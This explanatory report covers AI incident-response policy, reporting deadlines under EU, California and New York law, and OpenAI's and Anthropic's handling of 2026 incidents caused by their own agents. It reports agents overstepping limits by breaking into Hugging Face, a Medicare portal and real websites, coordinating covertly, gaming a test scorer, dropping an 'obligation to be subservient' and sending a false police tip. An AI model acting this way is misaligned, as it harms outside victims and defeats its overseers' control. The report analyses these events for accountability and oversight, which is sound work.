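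Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its voluntary policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. This process suits a model release, which a company can spend weeks planning, but it would be slow in an overnight emergency. OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework in August 2026, after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

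In September OpenAI added a process for incidents in which its models behave in unexpected or concerning ways. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* explains how the company will track, investigate and disclose them. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that, alongside the framework, the company disclosed six such incidents from the previous six months and introduced a new process for reporting safety issues internally.

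The Future of Life Institute recorded that Google DeepMind aims to share information with governments if it finds that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability and poses a serious risk to public safety that the company has not brought under control. This would apply to a model that could help build a weapon, but it would not obviously apply to the dosing error, which came from a lack of ability.

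### Fixed triggers or judgement?

A provider can write its plan as fixed rules, so that a particular measurement always leads to a particular response, or it can leave each decision to the people on duty. Rules allow a faster response. In 2012 faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour, which is about as long as many companies would need to arrange a meeting. Speed matters most when the harm is irreversible. Once a user has received instructions for making a pathogen, the provider can't take them back, so O'Brien and colleagues want software to block such answers without waiting for a person.

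However, a company can easily choose a bad trigger. In their case of the model that hijacks requests, 15% of its answers, and later 30%, have nothing to do with what the user asked. The company automatically cuts off everyone except a few essential customers if 3% of answers are unsatisfactory. But only about one in ten of the strange answers reaches a person who can complain, because software receives the rest. If the 3% limit counts all answers, it takes effect only when the strange ones reach 30%, and only if every person who sees one complains.

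The limit cannot identify the cause, so the staff on duty study the remaining customers' strange answers. They notice that all the answers concern biology and conclude by 5 a.m. that someone or something has hacked the system. The chief executive is asleep, but the playbook lets the shift lead shut the model down completely. The response uses both fixed rules and judgement, and the shift lead can exercise judgement only because someone had granted that authority in advance.

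Automatic triggers can also go off when they shouldn't. Anyone who learned how many complaints would shut down the model could file them from a few thousand fake accounts and take it offline. An attacker who is automatically blocked also learns that the provider has noticed, when investigators might prefer to watch for a while and identify the attacker.

In a related area, Anthropic has moved away from fixed rules for developing and releasing new models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it originally committed to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It replaced that policy in February (Anthropic, 2026). Its commitments to delay a model now depend largely on what competitors are doing, although it may pause in other circumstances. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses alone, less careful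 ones will set the pace of development, and that fixed lists of safeguards proved too rigid.

These arguments are much weaker for incidents. A provider can turn off one feature for an evening and restore it the next morning without losing its place in the industry. Setting a limit is also much easier for a known type of error than for an ability that no model has yet shown.

Leaving everything to judgement makes it hard to hold a provider to its commitments. Stelling and colleagues object to phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" because outsiders can't tell whether a company that used them has done what it committed to. OpenAI says it will investigate, escalate and remedy potential incidents "as appropriate". A company that would lose millions from a shutdown may easily persuade itself that a shutdown isn't appropriate.

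The way medical trials are paused offers a useful compromise. AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Eli Lilly all paused trials during the COVID-19 pandemic after participants fell ill, before anyone knew whether the treatment was the cause. The researcher in charge of a study must report such an event. Either the company or an independent safety board can then stop the trial, and regulators review the board's advice on whether to restart it. O'Brien and colleagues admit that this can be cumbersome, since AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one trial. Toyota lets anyone on its production line pause it by pulling a cord.

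An AI provider could make it easy to stop a model and harder to restart it. An automatic trigger or a duty analyst could turn off one feature for an hour. Senior staff could extend the pause or shut down the whole model, and someone who isn't responsible for the model's revenue would decide when to restore it. Most customers would barely notice a mistaken one-hour pause, but it could disrupt a hospital or an ambulance service. The provider should check that these customers' fallbacks work before it switches on any automatic trigger.

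## Which incidents must be reported, to whom and how fast?

In the invented case of the children's medicine app, a child went into intensive care and the provider's lawyer had to work out which authorities to tell. If the model was one of the most capable on the market, EU rules would give the provider 15 days to report the incident after learning that the model had contributed to it. California would probably not require a report, because its law mainly covers disasters and models that escape control. Neither would require a separate report of the nurse's near miss.

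### The EU's rules for the most capable models

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must report serious incidents, and possible ways to correct them, to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Its only deadline for these reports is "without undue delay", in the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. The duty has applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers for breaking it since August 2, 2026, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

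The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns that phrase into deadlines in days. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Providers that haven't signed must still report incidents, but they have no fixed deadline.

The Code, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets a deadline for each kind of harm:

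- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights or a model copying out its own weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health, to property or to the environment, or for a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights

Each deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, even indirectly. The provider doesn't need proof, since the Code also covers links that it suspects "with reasonable likelihood". A hacked server has a shorter deadline than a death, probably because the authorities can still limit the damage from a breach or a power failure, whereas connecting a death to a chatbot often takes time.

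The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement. It also covers what the provider has done and what it recommends the authorities do. The root cause analysis, including the prompts and outputs that led to the harm, can come later. The provider sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

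The Code and the Act don't quite match on what counts as a serious incident. The Act, as quoted on Springlex, defines one by its results, such as a death or serious damage to property. Stealing a model's weights doesn't hurt anyone by itself, and under the Code, the Act's definitions prevail over the Code's own. A provider could therefore argue that it need not report a theft until harm follows. The AI Office could reply that losing weights worth billions is itself serious harm to property, and that the Code explicitly names this kind of theft. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves open.

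### A separate duty for high-risk systems, now postponed

The AI Act also requires incident reports for "high-risk" systems, which are finished products for sensitive uses such as hiring, education or border control. If a company builds a hiring tool on Claude, that company, not Anthropic, would normally have to report incidents with the tool. Under *Article 73*, it must notify the authority in the country where the incident happened as soon as it establishes that the tool is linked to the incident, or is reasonably likely to be, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

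The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, has indirectly delayed this duty. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the rules that decide which systems are high-risk will not apply until December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 73 itself, which took effect in August 2026, but the article seems to cover no systems until those rules apply.

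Even then, many existing systems will be exempt. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the rules cover a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes.

The Omnibus also changes who receives some reports. When one company makes both the model and the system built on it, its incident reports will generally go to the AI Office, which must pass them to the national authority. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) treats this as part of a wider shift of enforcement to the AI Office, which also gained powers to inspect companies and, in serious cases, order a system off the market.

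### California and New York

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) has been in force since January 1, 2026. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which means any of four things:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a "catastrophic risk" becomes real and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury
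- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not during a test designed to provoke this

A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded human control. The Tumbler Ridge shooting falls well outside this definition. It had fewer than 50 victims, and a shooting by a person doesn't meet the second condition, regardless of what ChatGPT told the attacker.

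A developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It copies California's definition of an incident almost word for word but allows only 72 hours to report one, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. Without the second condition, a company could gain time by delaying its determination. Governor Kathy Hochul's December 2025 description of the deal, quoted in Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge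 AI Legislation* (2025), mentioned only the determination.

New York's legislature originally passed a much broader bill in 2025. It also covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that (Willkie, 2025). Reportable incidents could have included break-ins by outsiders, according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that it moved closer to California's law. The change matters most for theft of model weights, which the 2025 bill would probably have made reportable before anyone was hurt.

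Both states' reporting duties cover anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The fines in both laws apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a smaller developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but doesn't face these fines.

| | EU: general-purpose models | EU: high-risk systems | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
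|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | August 2, 2025 | In practice, December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| What counts | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; disrupted infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law. The Code adds serious security breaches | The same harms as in the Act, without the Code's addition | Weight theft or loss of control that injures someone; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | The same as California |
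| Who reports | Providers of models with systemic risk | The company that provides the system | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | The same as California |
| Who receives it | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | 2, 10 or 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger |
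| What becomes public | No duty to publish reports | No duty to publish reports | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |
| Highest penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The same where the AI Office supervises; otherwise national rules | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

A provider with annual revenue of $30 billion could in principle be fined $900 million in the EU for failing to report, but at most $1 million for a first violation in either state.

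### Stolen on Monday, noticed on Thursday

Suppose thieves copy a model's weights on Monday, February 1, 2027, when New York's law will be in force. The provider, a large company that has signed the EU's Code, offers the model in Europe, California and New York. Its security team discovers the theft at 9 a.m. on Thursday, February 4. So far, nobody has been hurt.

All these laws set deadlines based on what the provider knows, so no deadline started running on Monday. The Code's five-day deadline starts running on Thursday, so the provider must get its first report to the AI Office in Brussels by Tuesday, February 9, even if it is an American company. It doesn't have to report the theft to California or New York, because the theft hasn't injured anyone. The EU's high-risk rules don't apply either, and after December 2027 they would apply only if a high-risk system had caused one of the listed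 harms.

On February 16, again at 9 a.m., the police inform the provider that the thieves have used the model to attack a hospital's computers. A patient was seriously injured as a result, and the thieves seem to be preparing to attack other hospitals. This starts several clocks at once:

| Due | Report | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, February 17, 9 a.m. | Warning to the police or another suitable authority about the imminent danger | California and New York, 24 hours |
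| Thursday, February 18 | Disruption of the hospital, if it is serious and irreversible | EU Code, 2 days |
| Friday, February 19, 9 a.m. | Critical safety incident | New York, 72 hours |
| Wednesday, March 3 | Critical safety incident | California, 15 days |
| Wednesday, March 3 | Serious harm to the patient's health | EU Code, 15 days |

Neither state's law makes an exception to the 24-hour warning when the police already know about the danger, though the warning may add little in that case. If the patient dies, the Code's ten-day deadline also applies.

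In this example the police knew which model the thieves had used, but often nobody will know. The provider has no logs from a stolen copy, so it depends on outsiders to connect an attack to its model. If they never do, the reporting deadlines in California and New York never start running, even though people have been hurt.

If the model itself copied out its weights by deceiving the people who monitored it, California and New York could require a report even without an injury, provided the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York's deadline would be 9 a.m. on Sunday, February 7, two days before the EU's.

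### Has Washington displaced the state laws?

President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes the growing conflict between the states and Washington. An executive order cannot strike down a state law by itself; that takes an act of Congress, a federal rule that Congress has authorised, or a court ruling. Hochul signed New York's final version more than three months after the order, and neither state's reporting duty appears to have been displaced so far.

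California's law does not apply where federal law overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A secrecy clause in a defence contract might therefore excuse a provider from reporting an incident to California.

Both states also let developers report under federal rules instead, if the state has formally approved those rules as roughly equivalent or stricter. New York would still receive a copy of each report. California's law doesn't require one, so its Office of Emergency Services could know less than New York about incidents at companies based in California.

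### Other ways to report an incident

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases, run by a nonprofit and drawn mostly from news reports, to which anyone can submit a case. The OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically scans the news for incidents. These databases help people spot patterns across companies, but they miss whatever never reaches the press, and a rise in their totals may only mean that journalists have become more interested. Signatories of the EU's Code promise to check such databases, along with police reports, social media and research papers, for incidents involving their own models.

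California and New York must also give the public a way to report critical safety incidents. Their offices must review reports from developers, but can choose whether to review those from the public. In California, employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents can report concerns to the attorney general. The law protects them from retaliation if they reasonably believe that the developer has broken this law or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. For these employees, the law uses a wider definition of an incident than it does for company reports, and includes a theft of model weights even if it only damages property.

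Large developers must also send both states summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. Officials can therefore learn about some dangers before an incident happens.

These requirements don't ensure that a warning reaches other providers. If one company discovers a jailbreak that works on everyone's models, California may forward its report to the governor, the legislature, state agencies or the federal government, but the law doesn't provide for sharing it with competitors. The clearinghouse in the US executive order of June 2, 2026 could help spread such warnings if providers use it. However, reporting to a federal clearinghouse would not satisfy either state's reporting duty unless that state had approved the federal rules behind it.

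The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026. It could be valuable if a model spread across borders, or if one government mistook an accident for an attack. But governments can only share what they know, and in the hypothetical theft, neither state law would have required the provider to tell American officials anything during the first two weeks. They would have had to hear about it from EU officials or from the provider, if it chose to tell them.

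### The case for hearing early

Officials can do the most about stolen model weights before anyone uses them, while they can still look for the thieves and warn likely targets. California's legislature wanted reports so that the government could "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" to emerging threats. But the legislature's definition of a reportable incident undermines that aim because it doesn't require companies to report a theft until somebody has been injured.

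Short deadlines also help preserve evidence. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission argues that the signs leading up to an incident are often scattered and easily overwritten. A company that waits a month to start its report may have already deleted the logs with the relevant prompts.

Companies have reasons to delay reporting incidents, since early disclosure can bring lawsuits and bad press. Australia learned only in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its health data portals in June.

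### Objections to short deadlines and wide definitions

Critics of short deadlines worry that companies will have to report before they understand what happened. After 72 hours, an investigator may still be wrong about the cause, and a mistaken report could lead officials to investigate the wrong problem. The laws mostly allow for this uncertainty. Both states require only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer can amend the report later. The Code lets a provider record that it doesn't yet have some of the information. Its two-day report is still demanding, because the provider has to describe a chain of events it may have only begun to reconstruct.

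The risk that a report will be used in a lawsuit is harder to dismiss. The Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts that this will hold in practice. New York's law, as published on the New York State Senate website, gives individuals no right to sue over violations and lets a developer argue that someone else caused the harm. But it doesn't stop people from suing under other laws, and they might try to obtain the report as evidence. OpenAI faces 41 lawsuits over one shooting, so it has more to fear from such evidence than from a $1 million fine for not reporting. Low fines therefore encourage companies to read the definitions of reportable incidents narrowly.

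Reports could also help attackers. A full account of a working jailbreak is close to a set of instructions, and a list of unfixed weaknesses would be worth stealing. California and New York therefore exempt incident reports from public-records requests. California's officials may share them with the legislature and the governor, but even those copies may be redacted to protect trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). This secrecy protects the details but also keeps researchers and other companies from learning much from the reports.

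Broad definitions can also produce too many reports. The Code's category for breaches of fundamental-rights law could cover a chatbot revealing private data or helping a landlord discriminate. A model with hundreds of millions of users might contribute to many such breaches. Providers may combine similar incidents in one report, which reduces paperwork, but the AI Office would still have to find the urgent cases.

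These objections are weakest for stolen weights. Thefts of the most capable models should be rare, a company can report one without revealing how to repeat it, and early notice helps officials most in these cases. California and New York could drop the injury condition for theft and keep the rest of their definitions narrow. They could also follow the Code in asking for a brief notice first and the full analysis later, which would make New York's 72-hour deadline easier to defend.

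### What regulators have disclosed so far

Regulators have published almost nothing about the reports they have received. California's first summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's follows in 2028, and the EU's rules don't require the AI Office to publish one. Official figures therefore don't show how many incidents companies reported in 2026 or whether they met the deadlines.

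California's summary may not reveal much either. It will combine and anonymise the incidents, and few companies train models large enough to fall under the law, so officials may have to leave out details that would identify one of them. If the total is zero, readers won't know whether nothing happened, nothing met the narrow definition, or a company failed to report. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that it is also unclear what happens after a company reports. California's office must review each report, but the law doesn't require it to investigate the incident or tell the company what to fix.

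## How did OpenAI and Anthropic respond when their own agents caused the incident?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both had to respond to incidents that their own AI agents caused. An agent is a model that uses software tools and takes many steps without a person approving each one. In the most serious incident, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI later called this a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had no user to ban, so it had to stop and investigate its own work.

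### Why rules for released models weren't enough

The break-in happened while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. Agents that were supposed to work alone began to cooperate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used a message board OpenAI hadn't authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

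Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. An incident response policy limited to customer-facing models would therefore have covered very little of the incident. It might have covered none, since OpenAI was testing Sol with reduced safeguards.

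OpenAI was protecting outsiders better from its customers' agents than from its own. After the incident, it built a test to measure how often a model compromises computer systems during ExploitGym. With the instructions and supporting software that ChatGPT uses, the rate could fall to less than a hundredth. Another safeguard, which reviews an agent's risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI checked for its technical report.

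OpenAI had a good reason to leave some safeguards off, because it can't measure a model's full hacking ability if a filter blocks the attempts. But a monitor that only watches the agent and alerts a person doesn't block anything. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but didn't run them on these tests.

### Three warnings before the break-in

More than six weeks earlier, in late May, an internal OpenAI team had noticed an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.

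On June 27 a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop it.

On July 5, after the agents had overloaded a software service they shared, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline, preserved its data, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. OpenAI resumed its security tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

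Somebody noticed each time, so detection was not the main failure in these weeks. The leaders responsible for the July response didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant, although another team had seen one in May. On June 27 the responders knew that agents were using one but made the wrong decision. In July they repaired the service but restarted the tests within two days, before anyone understood why the agents were attacking it.

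OpenAI published two accounts of the incident on August 26, which differ slightly in how much blame the company accepts. The technical report says the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the blog post says they "should have".

### Hugging Face found the intruders first

The main break-in lasted from Saturday, July 11, to Monday, July 13. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and keys, and downloaded four private collections of source code.

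Hugging Face detected the intrusion that week, removed the attackers, replaced the stolen credentials and told the police. It published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI didn't know either. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's first useful alert, at 12:03 UTC on July 19, concerned its own systems. Responders began to stop the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, and gained administrator control of a research cluster.

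On July 20, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, so the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement the next day.

Once OpenAI knew what had happened, it quickly told the victim and the public, but it took longer to shut down the model. OpenAI had stopped all known work with that family of models by July 23, and ended training and use of the main one on July 25. It then found another version from the same family still running, and shut it down on July 29, ten days after the alert. To be sure it has taken a model offline in an emergency, a provider needs to already have a complete list of the copies it is running.

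Commercial AI models also refused to help Hugging Face investigate the attack, a problem that few response plans consider. Its staff wanted the models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct what had happened, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator pasting in attack commands from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers.

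OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders access to its models for security work. A provider could offer any victim this kind of access as soon as it notifies them, which is when they need it most. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wanted much more, namely the full details of the hack and $100 million worth of computing resources to build defences.

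### What the first statement left out

OpenAI's first statement, OpenAI (2026), appeared within two days of the alert, so it was bound to be incomplete. It described agents "hyperfocused" on finding solutions to the test and didn't mention the warnings in May, June and early July. On July 28, OpenAI added that no model planned for upcoming release had helped to exploit Hugging Face. The August technical report revealed that a model related to Astra, OpenAI's next model, had taken part in the July 19 activity against OpenAI's own systems. The July 28 statement was accurate, but it could easily have reassured readers more than the facts justified.

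Executives at other AI companies pressed for details within days. OpenAI promised a technical report once its review was complete but gave no date, according to Fortune (2026). The 37-page report came 36 days after the first statement. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report is noticeably less technical than Hugging Face's July report and omits the instructions OpenAI gave the agents.

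The instructions matter because OpenAI blames the incident partly on impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Outsiders can't judge whether the instructions gave the agents an acceptable way to give up.

### The Medicare breach

OpenAI took far longer to notify the Australian government. On June 18, one of its research models entered a restricted statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told Services Australia, which runs Medicare, about the access 84 days later, on September 10, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

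Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on September 23. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent had opened both public and non-public files. Albanese said the agent was not believed to have reached any personal information, according to *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026), and OpenAI's review found no sign that it had opened individual records. Three other government systems may also have been affected. Albanese described the breach in a speech to the United Nations and complained to Sam Altman about the late notice, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026).

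How badly OpenAI behaved depends largely on when it discovered the breach, which is unknown. If it noticed in June, it kept quiet for almost three months. If it found the breach while searching old records after the Hugging Face incident, the delay might have been a few weeks, and the worse failure would be that its monitoring had missed a break-in at a government agency. By July 28 OpenAI was already telling the owners of other services that its models had used exposed passwords, but Australia heard nothing for another 44 days.

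The Australian government may be responsible for some of the last 13 days of delay, between the notice and the announcement. Emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show delays inside the government too.

### Cases that others made public

In early September outsiders revealed that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki and used it to exchange tips on cheating in tests. OpenAI had known about the takeover but hadn't disclosed it. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI didn't say in its response what it had known or when it had learned of the takeover.

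Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that agents had reached 12 more websites. They had requested one news address tens of thousands of times on a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University, and their requests left one user's access key in a log that anyone could read. OpenAI had acknowledged that its agents targeted other sites but had published details only for Hugging Face.

OpenAI explained, according to SiliconANGLE, that it had handled the two kinds of case differently. It treated the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident, so it followed a standard response and made the incident public the next day. It saw the wiki as another example of misalignment, in which a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intended, and it had already described similar behaviour in its research. That distinction may make sense to the researchers studying the model, but it makes no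 difference to the wiki's owner, because strangers' software has taken over the site either way.

OpenAI conceded that its disclosure practices "need to expand" and said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such cases, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. In one of the first six cases OpenAI published under its September framework, an agent removed its "obligation to be subservient", according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026).

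OpenAI disclosed four more incidents in October, involving financial, medical and government data. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI rated two of the incidents "critical" but didn't discover or disclose them until months after they happened. By then it had published 19 cases, most from May or June.

The series gives outsiders information they wouldn't otherwise have, including cases that embarrass the company. But OpenAI chooses what goes into it, as it does with its threat reports, so outsiders can't tell from the number of cases how often its agents misbehave.

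### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic disclosed its first cases on July 30, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. Several of its models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to real systems during pre-release security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet.

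Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected.

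People had set up these tests wrongly, which makes Claude's behaviour look more excusable, and Anthropic checked whether that fully explained it. Its researchers edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the systems were real. Mythos 5 still attacked, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic published that record for others to study. It concluded that the behaviour was misaligned but narrow, because Claude kept to the assigned exercise, never worked with other agents and never tried to hide its actions. It thought such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

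On October 9, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

One of these cases involved an ordinary released model and no cyberattack. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it probably wasted little time. But the department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

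Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This measure is blunt and makes some tests less realistic, but it doesn't depend on recognising bad behaviour in time. It doesn't cover internal use, where some of the October cases occurred.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier for agents that still have access. It looks for attempts to break out of a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

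### The timelines compared

| | Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Medicare portal (OpenAI) | Partner's security tests (Anthropic) | Philadelphia tip (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | July 11–13 | June 18 | Unknown | July, day unknown |
| Company detects it | July 19 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Containment | Tests from July 19; last known version of the model July 29 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
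| Notice to the victim | July 20 | September 10 | Given, date unknown | About two months after the tip |
| Publication | July 21 | September 23, by Australia | July 30 | October 9 |
| Event to detection | 8 days | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Event to notice | 9 days | 84 days | Unknown | About two months |
| Event to publication | 10 days | 97 days | Unknown | 70 to 100 days |

For Hugging Face, the gaps run from the first day of the break-in.

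OpenAI responded fastest to the Hugging Face break-in, which Hugging Face had already detected, reported to the police and described publicly. In the Medicare and Philadelphia cases, the victims apparently hadn't noticed anything, and OpenAI took two to three months to notify them. Three cases are too few to prove that publicity made the difference. The Hugging Face break-in was also much more serious, so a company would reasonably investigate it first.

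The blanks in the table are also a problem. Without the date a company first knew of an incident, outsiders can't tell whether it was slow to detect the incident or slow to disclose it, and the two need different remedies. Both companies could add that date to every case they publish without helping attackers.

### What METR was allowed to examine

OpenAI let METR and Redwood see far more than outsiders normally do. Three researchers spent a total of six days at its offices and received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited the researchers back twice, the second time to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they objected that their data was incomplete.

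Their findings changed the public account of the incident. OpenAI had said in July that the agents were looking for solutions to the test, but METR found that they had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of starting the message board. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept those answers. Telling the agents clearly how OpenAI would score the test might therefore have stopped them, but hiding the answers better would not have. OpenAI's scorer did not actually make the check they were trying to get around.

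But OpenAI decided what the researchers could investigate. After a plane crash, a public body normally makes that decision, not the airline. The scope covered the agents' behaviour up to July 13 but excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the quality of OpenAI's investigation and its planned repairs. METR therefore couldn't assess why staff let the test continue on June 27, which is probably the most important question about the company's response.

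OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR says that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR took no payment, though it used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It admits it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some editing decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, but any investigator who needs a company's invitation will face this pressure.

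According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's work. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the latest models it intended to release, and moved staff to security and safety work. In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The pause delayed the company in a competitive market, so it is better evidence that OpenAI took the incident seriously than a promise would be.

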